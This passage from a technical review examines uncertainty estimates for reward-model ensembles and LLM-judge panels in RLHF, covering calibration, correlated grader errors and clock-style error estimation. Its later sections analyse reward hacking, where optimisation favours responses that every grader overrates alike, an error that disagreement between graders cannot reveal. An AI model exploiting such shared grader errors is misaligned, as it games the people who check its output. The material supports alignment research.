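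The constants can also change which response looks more uncertain. Suppose one member scores two responses 0 and 0, and another scores them 1 and −1, so the members are equally far apart on both. If the second member's constant for this prompt rises by 5, its scores become 6 and 4, and the first response looks more uncertain. If the constant falls by 5, the scores become −4 and −6, and the second response looks more uncertain. A developer who subtracts a penalty for disagreement would then penalize one response more than the other for no good reason.

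Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and the minimum lose their meaning too. In the example with scores of 1 and 0 against 6 and 5, the minimum always comes from the first member, so the second has no effect. Subtracting each member's average score over a dataset would remove an overall offset, but not one that varies from prompt to prompt.

Their repair is to add a small penalty to the training loss for each pair:

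η · (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))².

The penalty is η times the squared sum of the two scores, so it is η for the member that scores the pair 1 and 0, and 121η for the member that scores it 6 and 5. Both members can keep their margin of 1 and reduce the penalty to zero by shifting their scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which also removes their disagreement. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook this step, although a penalty weight of zero was best for some base models in its own search for settings.

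The penalty places the zero point midway between the two responses of each training pair, so scores still can't be used to compare the quality of responses to different prompts. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the ensemble members will have the same zero point for an unfamiliar prompt. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the scale.

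The alternative, as with the ambiguity, is to measure the spread of the margins r_k(y) − r_k(y′), in which the constants cancel. This requires a second response y′, which a preference dataset always contains but a reinforcement learning run may have to generate.

One can also convert each margin to a probability and measure the spread of the probabilities, but the two measures emphasise different pairs of responses. If two members give margins of −1 and 1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. If they give margins of 4 and 6, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998. The margins are 2 apart in both cases, but the probabilities are far apart only in the first, where the members disagree about which response is better.

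A Bayesian head has a similar problem. Any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so the comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. Replacing z with z − z′ in the formula for u removes this part and gives the uncertainty of the margin.

### An early test with a known answer

Gleave and Irving tested whether this kind of uncertainty is useful for choosing which comparisons to label. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters, and they used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step their program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for only one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried three ways of choosing it:

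- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%
- the comparison to which a randomly selected member gave the highest reward
- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities had the largest variance.

None of these rules for choosing which pairs to label did significantly better than choosing at random. This was surprising because a similar method had reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks in an earlier study. Gleave and Irving's explanation for the failure of the 50% rule is that it favours pairs that people disagree about, where a single label carries little information. Using the variance between ensemble members should have avoided this problem by isolating epistemic uncertainty.

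The failure might have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a bad rule for using them, or comparisons that were all about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probabilities, which human labels do not provide. They therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle, treating its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from these probabilities, so a summary with a 70% chance of winning according to the oracle had a 70% chance of being labelled the winner. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these labels.

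The researchers measured the ensemble's error on each pair as the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's. They compared this error with the variance between members using a rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the pairs by uncertainty also sorts them by error and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.25 for ensembles of three and reached 0.36 for ensembles of 42. Even the best ensemble's uncertainty accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36² ≈ 0.13). Bootstrapping the data made no significant difference.

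The zero-point problem cannot explain the weak correlation, because Gleave and Irving measured the variance of pairwise probabilities. Having too few members explains it at most in part, since the correlation was still weak with 42 members, which is enough to estimate the spread fairly precisely. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They conjectured that staying close to the pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed but removes the diversity that uncertainty estimates need. If so, several smaller pretrained models might be better for estimating uncertainty than one large one.

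Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining the reward models separately increases disagreement, which supports part of this explanation. The finding does not show that the additional disagreement falls on the pairs where the ensemble is wrong. Disagreement would still not reveal an error that all the separately pretrained models share.

The test covered only one task, summarisation, and the oracle was itself a reward model. Any bias that the oracle shared with the ensemble, such as a bias towards long summaries, therefore did not count as an error. The correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and its errors could be different, and quite possibly lower, if errors were measured against human judgment.

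### Calibrated on average, wrong on individual pairs

The ensemble's disagreement was a poor guide to its errors, but Gleave and Irving found that its average predictions were well calibrated. Summaries it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time.

The standard measure of this property is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, for instance 60–70% and 70–80%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened:

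ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|,

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, p_b is their average and f_b is the observed frequency. For preference pairs there is a complication. Datasets often list the preferred response first, in which case the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each pair in both orders.

The ECE can be zero even if every probability the model predicts is wrong. Suppose a model gives the favoured response a 70% chance of winning in each of 200 pairs. The true probability is 50% for 100 of the pairs and 90% for the other 100. The favoured response wins 70% of the time overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but each prediction is off by 20 points. A second model that also predicts 70% for 200 pairs, where the true probability is 70% for every pair, has an ECE of zero and no error. Gleave and Irving's oracle could distinguish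 these two models.

An uncertainty estimate should add information about individual predictions. If an ensemble predicts the correct probability for half of its response pairs and is off by 20 percentage points on the rest, its members should disagree more on the second half. The ensemble's average prediction can be calibrated whether or not they do.

Calibration is still worth having for its own sake, and training on majority labels can damage it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* therefore recommends keeping annotators' confidence levels and training with a loss such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compared models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four responses, and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, with exceptions.

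### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: 20 separate heads, 8 LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. It then sorts the pairs into four groups by whether the prediction is confident and whether it matches the human preference.

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines these counts into one score. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. Then

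score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

When α is 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. When α is 1, it is CT minus CF, divided by the total number of pairs, which depends more on accuracy. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

The table applies the score to three imaginary reward models, each of which gets 80 of 100 pairs right.

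| Reward model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident mostly when right | 40 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Confident on a random half | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always confident | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |

Only the model in the top row has a useful uncertainty estimate: 95% of its confident predictions are right, compared with 80% for the others. But with α = 0.2, the model that is always confident scores almost as well. A model can therefore rank high on accuracy alone, even if it can't flag errors.

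The methods were trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. The base models were ordinary Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. LoRA and dropout were used only with models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation they require.

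The Bayesian head ranked first in most settings but fell behind the separate heads when trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The choice and size of the base model mattered more than the method. The separate heads and the Bayesian head rely on embeddings they cannot change, and they did much better with a Skywork model than with an ordinary language model. With an ordinary language model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the network itself. Most earlier studies started from ordinary language models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that they could probably have got better results with a different base model. Part of the Skywork models' advantage comes from predicting preferences more accurately, which the ranking score rewards, but they also made more confident correct predictions.

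Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, confident errors did not fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose.

All four methods were similarly well calibrated, with an ECE typically below 0.1. This is partly because the researchers first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. ECE values from other studies may not be comparable. Zhai and colleagues, for instance, rescaled the margins before calculating the ECE and got values around 0.5.

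*RewardUQ* also measures how far the bounds on the preference probability are violated on average, and this error was small too, typically below 0.04. However, the error only counts bounds that are too tight, so an interval from 0 to 1 would have zero error. Calibration was generally good, but the error of the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Keeping the most certain half

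Another way to test an uncertainty estimate is to discard the predictions it marks as least certain and check whether the rest are more accurate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did this on three datasets of ratings for single responses. They started every method from the same existing reward model, kept the half of the test items with the lowest estimated uncertainty, and measured the mean squared error on that half. The baseline was a reward model without an uncertainty estimate, tested on random halves.

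| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall score) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The ensemble had a lower error than the baseline on all three datasets, by 29%, 68% and 36%. Some of the improvement may come from averaging several models, which would also have helped on a random half. Some also comes from the kind of items the ensemble selected. Pan and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, and the variance of the ratings in each half can be calculated from the error and R². On UltraFeedback, it was about 3.4 in the random halves and 1.3 in the half the ensemble was most certain about. The ensemble had mostly kept responses with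 similar ratings, for which even a constant guess would have a fairly low error. The share of variation left unexplained fell only from 44% to 37%.

Pan and colleagues use a single reward model rather than an ensemble. It predicts quantiles of the rating, such as the value that 10% of ratings would fall below, and these quantiles divide the scale into intervals. On a separate calibration set of rated responses, they count how many neighbouring intervals are needed to cover each true rating, always using the narrowest block of a given count. They then find the smallest count that covers about 90% of these ratings and give each new response the narrowest block of that many intervals. The width of this block is the uncertainty. This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees that the blocks contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, provided that the new responses come from the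 same distribution as the calibration set. Pan and colleagues caution that the estimates may become unreliable if reinforcement learning shifts the distribution severely.

The method gave the lowest error on every dataset, but this does not show that it measures epistemic uncertainty better than an ensemble does. Its quantiles describe how widely ratings scatter, including from disagreement between raters. When the target is a single noisy rating, this scatter is part of the error, so a method that predicts it has an advantage. An ensemble's members may agree on the average rating of a controversial response and still be far from the single rating in the test set. If a developer wants to know where more labels would improve the reward model, the scatter is a distraction, as it was for Gleave and Irving's 50% rule.

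### What the spread is made of

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found that its ten reward heads gave noticeably different scores to the same responses. To check whether the heads differed only by constant offsets, the paper also measured the margins between preferred and rejected responses, where such offsets cancel. The margins also varied substantially across heads, so offsets cannot be the whole explanation. The paper concludes that the heads had learned different preferences.

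Another possible explanation is that much of the variance is left over from the heads' random initial weights, since they trained for only half a pass through the data, with a low learning rate. For a linear head on a frozen network, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could end up. If all ten heads had trained to completion on the same comparisons, they should have reached nearly the same margins wherever the data determine them. Fully fine-tuned networks can settle on different solutions, so the figures for these heads do not show how much ten separately fine-tuned reward models would vary. The paper also did not test whether the variance was higher for responses that the heads scored wrongly.

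*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses mathematically how random initialization affects an ensemble's spread. In directions that the training data leave undetermined, each member keeps its random initial weights, so the spread depends on their scale, α. The ensemble's variance in those directions is (α/τ)² times the exact Bayesian variance, where τ is the scale of the Bayesian prior. Doubling α therefore quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even though the data are the same. Where training does determine the predictions, the members' disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty.

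In the undetermined case, the factor is the same for every input, so it does not change how inputs rank by uncertainty. Choosing what to label or discard depends only on this ranking. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward also depends on the size of the uncertainty, so the penalty needs tuning against some outside measure of quality.

Ensemble disagreement can also fail to rank inputs by their error, especially when the inputs are unfamiliar. The clearest recent measurement comes not from reward models but from world models, which predict how an environment will change. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five networks trained with different seeds had a correlation of 0.68 with their error when the actions resembled those a trained controller would take, but only 0.03 when the actions were random.

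## What can an ensemble not learn about its error when the true score is unknown?

In Gleave and Irving's test, disagreement among the members was only a weak indicator of which predictions were wrong, even with 42 members. Better training might make it a stronger indicator, but comparing the members' scores can't reveal an error that they all make. To detect that error, a developer needs either an outside measurement or an assumption about how the members' errors are related, and the usual assumptions are hard to justify for members trained on similar data.

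### The parts of a score

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the score that grader j gives to response y into three parts:

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y),

where x is the prompt and q is the true quality of the response. The term b_j is the grader's offset, the amount by which it overrates or underrates responses to this prompt on average. The term e_j is the remaining error, which varies between responses and averages zero over the responses that the language model might write. The equation only makes sense if all graders use the same scale, so Afrin and Shihab first rescale each grader's scores with constants estimated on separate data.

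An offset adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which one gets the highest score. The error e_j can affect this, and it has two parts of its own:

e_j = c + u_j.

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for all graders, and u_j is grader j's individual error, which is unrelated to c and to the other graders' individual errors. For example, an extra point that every grader gives for a confident tone is part of c, while a deduction that only grader j makes for bullet points is part of u_j.

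### The identification limit

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores cannot reveal the shared error. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every grader's error:

q′ = q + h and e_j′ = e_j − h.

The two changes cancel, so q′ + b_j + e_j′ equals the original score r_j for every grader and response. The distances between the graders' scores therefore stay the same, but the error of their mean changes by −h.

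Suppose three graders score a short reply 4, 5 and 6, and a long reply 9, 8 and 7. The table shows three possibilities for the true quality.

| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5 | 8 |
| Ambiguity | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Error of the mean if the true qualities are 5 and 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the mean if they are 6.5 and 6.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Error of the mean if they are 8 and 5 | −3 | +3 |

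All three possibilities fit the scores equally well, so any statistic computed only from the scores has the same value in each. In the last one, every grader favours length so strongly that the ensemble prefers the worse reply. Scoring more replies or adding more graders would not show which possibility is true, because h can take any value on each new reply and applies to each new grader too.

The same limit applies to comparisons. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined a common correction for LLM judges that prefer elaborate answers. The developer adds a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds of preferring answer a to answer b become

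θ_a − θ_b + γ(x_a − x_b),

where θ is quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and γ is the judge's bias. If an elaborate answer beats a terse one by 1.5 on this scale, the whole 1.5 could be quality, or bias, or any mixture. Raising the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering γ by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where all values of γ fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

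Software still returns an estimate of γ because the developer must also specify a prior, the values considered plausible before seeing any data. With the usual prior, the model treats any part of apparent quality that correlates with elaboration as bias. This assumes that elaborate answers are no better on average. Xu and colleagues built a test in which this was true. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's ranking recovered 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. In simulations where quality and elaboration were correlated, the correction began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

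A developer can, however, measure the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first by showing it the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues found that writing the same content at two levels of elaboration similarly makes γ measurable. This also relies on an assumption, that the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, but the developer can help ensure that it holds.

### Correlated errors

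Suppose that all J graders have the same error variance σ² and equal offsets, and that the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ. Their average covariance is then ρσ², and the earlier covariance formulas for an ensemble's error and ambiguity become

error variance of the mean = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

and

expected disagreement = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

The average here is over responses to a prompt instead of training sets, which changes what counts as covariance. If every possible training set produces a reward model that overrates long replies, the older formulas count the overrating as bias. Here the overrating raises ρ because it varies from one reply to the next.

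For four graders with σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the error variance more than triples and the disagreement falls by four fifths. A developer who knew σ², the error variance of a single grader, could work out ρ from the disagreement, but measuring σ² also requires the true quality. A disagreement of 0.15 could also come from four graders with σ² = 0.2 and no correlation. The error variance of their mean would be 0.05, 17 times smaller than the 0.85 at a correlation of 0.8.

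Unequal offsets would add to the disagreement without changing the ranking of the responses, like the arbitrary zero points of Bradley-Terry scores.

Errors can also be highly correlated between different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading LLM judges from different providers on RewardBench.

### Three clocks and no reference

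If errors were independent, disagreement would be enough to measure each grader's accuracy. Physicists have long relied on this to test clocks, because they have no perfect clock to compare them with. Gray and Allan (1974), in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, compare a clock with two others, a method now known as the three-cornered hat.

In terms of graders, let V₁₂ be the variance of the difference between the scores of graders 1 and 2 across many responses to a prompt. The true quality cancels from the difference, and the offsets only add a constant. If the errors are uncorrelated, with variances s₁², s₂² and s₃², then

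V₁₂ = s₁² + s₂², V₁₃ = s₁² + s₃², V₂₃ = s₂² + s₃².

Two graders would give one equation with two unknowns, but three graders give three equations with three unknowns. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

s₁² = (V₁₂ + V₁₃ − V₂₃)/2,

and the other two variances follow in the same way.

The next table applies the method to three graders whose individual errors have variances of 1, 2 and 3. In the middle column, all three also share an error of variance 4. In the last column, only graders 1 and 2 share that error.

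| | No shared error | Shared by all three | Shared by graders 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error variances | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 3 |
| V₁₂, V₁₃, V₂₃ | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 8, 9 |
| Estimated error variances | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 7 |
| True error variance of the mean | 0.67 | 4.67 | 2.44 |
| Estimated error variance of the mean | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |

If the graders share no error, the estimates are exactly right. Adding an error that all three graders share makes the error variance of their mean seven times as high, but the estimates do not change because the shared error cancels from every difference between the graders' scores. The estimates still rank the graders correctly.

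If only two graders share the error, the ranking is wrong as well. Grader 3 is the most accurate but appears the worst, because it disagrees with two graders that make the same mistakes. Two reward models built on one base model and a third built on another could easily produce this pattern. A developer who dropped the grader with the highest estimated error would then drop the best one.

Gray and Allan did not consider the need for independence a serious limitation for clocks. They argued that if an oscillator is important enough to measure, its owners have probably isolated it well enough from the others. They tested the method on simulated data for eight caesium clocks over 800 days. One clock was much more stable than the rest, yet the method estimated its stability very closely by combining the results from 21 groups of three. Being able to measure a grader's error using only worse graders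 would be very useful. But developers rarely isolate graders from each other. The graders often share a base model, training comparisons or a prompt.

### What remote sensing adds

Researchers who measure wind or soil moisture from satellites use a closely related method called triple collocation, which compares three measurements of the same place and time. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2021), in *Quadruple collocation analysis of buoy, scatterometer, and NWP winds*, list its assumptions:

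- A linear rescaling is enough to put the instruments on a common scale.
- The errors do not depend on the true value.
- The errors are uncorrelated, or their correlations are known.

The assumption that error does not depend on the true score is also doubtful for graders. An LLM judge that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 overrates poor responses and underrates excellent ones, so its error depends on quality. A linear rescaling can correct this only if the judge compresses the scale evenly.

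The uncorrelated-errors condition fails when one source is derived from the others. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares satellite winds with weather balloons but leaves the weather reconstruction ERA5 out of the calculation. ERA5 uses both balloon data and satellite winds, so including it would shrink its apparent error towards zero. For example, suppose two independent graders each have an error variance of 2, and a third always gives the average of their scores. The first two differ with a variance of 4, and the third differs from each of them with a variance of 1. The formula gives the third grader an error variance of (1 + 1 − 4)/2 = −1, although the true value is 1. A reward model trained on the combined scores of two LLM judges would have much the same problem if it were compared with those judges.

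A variance cannot be negative, so a negative estimate can serve as a warning that errors are correlated. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013), which applies the method to catalogues of astronomical radio sources, reports that correlated data often produce negative estimates. However, Gray and Allan point out that chance can also make the estimate for a very stable clock negative, and shared errors don't always produce negative estimates. The table above has none, even though the shared errors have variance 4.

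Two sources can also share errors because both measure something the third doesn't. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021), a study of ocean currents, predicts correlated errors between sources that capture detail the third one misses. Similarly, if two graders reward a friendly tone and the third checks only facts, the method treats the effect of tone on the two graders' scores as a shared error. This is correct if the target is factual accuracy, but not if users want a friendly reply. The method treats whatever all three graders have in common as the truth, including any bias they share.

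### Checking for partly shared errors

A fourth grader makes it possible to test the independence assumption to some extent. Four graders give six differences and only four unknown variances. If all the errors are independent, then

V₁₂ + V₃₄ = V₁₃ + V₂₄ = V₁₄ + V₂₃,

because each sum contains every grader's variance once. If graders 1 and 2 share an error, the first sum is smaller than the others. The check cannot distinguish this from an error that graders 3 and 4 share, and it has no power against an error common to all four.

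Sunkavalli (2026) uses a similar test in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*. His model assumes that all judges are equally sensitive to quality, equally sensitive to a single shared error, and otherwise independent, so every pair of judges should have the same covariance. He tested a panel of human raters and a panel of LLM judges from six providers, and both failed. The failure does not show which judges share errors, because covariances could also differ if some judges responded more strongly to quality than others.

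It can help if the developer knows where the judges came from. Suppose that judges from one model family share an extra error and that these family errors are independent. If two judges from the same family have a covariance of 7 and two judges from different families have a covariance of 5, the difference of 2 is the variance of the family error. Sunkavalli tried this on simulated scores from six judges in three families. The true family variances were 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49, and the estimates were 0.088, 0.248 and 0.488.

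The remaining covariance of 5 is the variance of quality plus the variance of any error that all the judges share, in unknown proportions. A prompt template used for the whole panel could cause such an error. Sunkavalli therefore advises against using his estimator on panels with a common prompt, whatever the tests show. An outside anchor with the same bias would not help, because an influence that acts equally on every judge and anchor cannot be distinguished from quality.

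### Regression without labels

Dror, Nadler and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression*, allow errors that depend on the true value. They compare each member's prediction with g, the best possible prediction from the input, and assume that the members' deviations from g are uncorrelated with each other. They also assume that the target's mean and variance are known. With the mean, they can calculate how far each member is too high or too low on average.

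With these averages removed, the covariance between members i and j is

C_ij = G + a_i + a_j,

where G is the variance of g and a_i is the covariance between member i's deviation and the target. Three members give three equations, which determine the three values of a if G is known. But G measures how predictable the target is, and Dror and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners would seldom know it. They also note that any guess between zero and the variance of the target gives a valid solution.

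Suppose the target has a variance of 10, each of three members has a variance of 8, and each pair has a covariance of 6. Then G + 2a = 6, so a = (6 − G)/2, and each member's covariance with the target is G + a = (6 + G)/2. The mean squared error of a member is its variance plus the target's variance, minus twice their covariance:

8 + 10 − (6 + G) = 12 − G.

The same predictions have an error of 2 if the target is perfectly predictable, which makes G 10, and an error of 8 if only 40% of its variance is predictable, which makes G 4.

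When the members differ in accuracy, changing G shifts all their estimated errors by the same amount, so the equations still determine their ranking. Dror and colleagues choose G by comparing the solutions with the strongest common pattern in the predictions. They justify this approach for members that are all close to g. They tested it on 18 prediction tasks with ten algorithms each, and on outside models that predicted protein levels in cancer cells and the positions of objects in images. The resulting weighted average generally did as well as the plain mean and median, and sometimes much better. It beat both on three of the four proteins.

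Dror and colleagues consider their assumption reasonable for members that are trained independently and are flexible enough to come close to g. Large reward models are flexible enough, but members trained on the same set of comparisons are not trained independently. If all members share an extra error that is unrelated to quality, every covariance rises by the variance of that error. For any given G, the method then underestimates each member's squared error by that variance, just as the three-cornered hat does.

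### Assuming that few errors are shared

Another approach allows some strong correlations as long as there are not many of them. Corrada-Emmanuel, Zahrebelski and Pantridge (2019), in *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors*, start from the full equation for a difference,

V₁₂ = s₁² + s₂² − 2c₁₂,

where c₁₂ is the covariance between the two errors. Ten members have ten unknown variances and 45 unknown covariances, but only 45 differences to estimate them from. Many solutions fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This favours solutions in which most covariances are zero.

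Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues apply the same rule to constant biases. Suppose three graders give average scores of 7, 5 and 5. The first grader may be 2 too high, or the other two may each be 2 too low. The rule selects the first explanation because its total bias is 2 rather than 4. In general, the rule treats the median grader as unbiased, so it can correct one biased grader out of three or two out of five. If most graders share a bias, the rule treats them as correct and the accurate ones as biased.

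The method was intended for machines such as self-driving cars, whose sensors normally work and occasionally fail. A similar case in a panel of judges would be one judge that starts to malfunction after a software update. A preference for long or confident answers is different, because most judges may have it from the start.

### Assuming that quality is the strongest signal

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors that many judges share. Its model has a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of hidden factors, such as quality and length, that affect many judges. The method inverts the covariance matrix of the scores, and the inverse shows how strongly two judges are related once all the others are taken into account. It then separates the direct links from the hidden factors and treats the strongest factor as quality.

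The proof that this recovers the right factors requires the effects of any two factors to be orthogonal across judges. If quality raises every judge's score equally, a length factor would have to raise some scores and lower others. An equally strong preference for length in every judge breaks this condition, and it is the kind of error that Afrin and Shihab proved to be undetectable. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the strongest factor might not be quality and suggest using a small set of human ratings in such cases.

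Two versions of CARE were tested on 12 datasets with human labels, using 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters. The basic version had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores and improved on the plain mean by an average of 17%. This suggests that quality, at least as the human raters understood it, was often the strongest factor.

The results for categories and preferences were more mixed. On three of those six datasets, the basic version was less accurate than averaging. On SHP, a collection of human preferences, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for averaging. The other version, which sorts responses into discrete types, was right 70% of the time on SHP but did worse than the basic version on two of the other datasets. On a new dataset, a developer would need labels to know which version to use.

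## What happens to the uncertainty estimate when a model is optimised against the ensemble?

CARE and the other methods for separating quality from error work on a fixed set of responses. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, however, favour responses that the graders overrate, so an ensemble that is accurate on ordinary responses can be badly wrong about the highest-scoring ones.

### Why high scores contain more error

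Suppose the true quality of a language model's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the ensemble's mean score is this quality plus an independent normal error, also with variance 1. The error averages zero over all responses. But if a developer samples 32 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its expected score is 2.93, half of which (1.46) is error. With 1,000 samples, the expected error of the selected response rises to 2.3.

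The winner's quality also rises with the number of responses sampled here, so selection exaggerates the improvement but doesn't reverse it. Overoptimisation requires a different pattern of errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless and the graders overrate it by 10 points. A sample of 32 responses has a 3% chance of containing one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. In a sample of 12,500, at least one is almost certain to appear and win. A test on a few hundred ordinary responses could easily miss the problem.

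Reinforcement learning makes overrated responses more common. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) start from the known result that, with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal outcome of training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Overrating a response by 0.3 points therefore multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 20 at β = 0.1 and about 400 at β = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from using a learned reward grows as the reward's errors get larger and as β gets smaller.

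The reward model's errors can also grow during optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how training moves the language model's responses out of the region where the reward model is reliable. The comparisons used to train the reward model then no longer represent the text it has to score. One remedy in the paper is to reweight those comparisons as the language model changes, so that the reward model fits the new responses better.

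### Ways of combining the scores

A developer can combine the members' scores more cautiously than by taking their mean. The simplest alternatives are the median and the minimum. Other rules subtract a multiple of the scores' variance or standard deviation from the mean. All of these rules assume that the members' scores share a zero point.

The next table applies them to four imaginary responses, each scored by five reward models.

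| Response | Members' scores | True quality | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members roughly right | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| One member fooled | 3, 3, 3, 3, 18 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| One member too harsh | 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 |
| All members fooled | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

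With the mean, one member that overrates a poor response can lift it above a sound one. The median prevents this as long as fewer than half the members overrate the poor response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the minimum works as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. But with the minimum, one member that underrates a good response can pull it below worse ones, and here the good response ranks last.

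Subtracting the variance or standard deviation lowers the score of any response on which the members disagree, including one that a single member underrates. Doubling all the scores doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a developer would have to retune the variance penalty. Every rule ranks the last response first, because all the members overrate it by similar amounts.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights, instead of their scores, to produce a single network. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that performs badly. According to *WARM*, it works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model because their weights remain linearly connected, which means the networks on the straight line between them also perform well. The method is meant to make the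 reward more robust to shifts in the responses and to inconsistent human preferences.

Scoring a response then takes one pass through one network, however many models were averaged. But a single network produces only one score, so the developer can no longer estimate uncertainty from disagreement between members. The averaged models must also start from the same pretrained model, which rules out the diversity that comes from separate pretraining runs.

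### An early success with simulated labels

Overoptimisation is expensive to measure with human raters, who would have to judge new responses throughout training. Coste and colleagues used a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the raters. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the smaller models. They could then check whether the language model's gold score rose along with its score from the smaller models.

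Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters. In some experiments, 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

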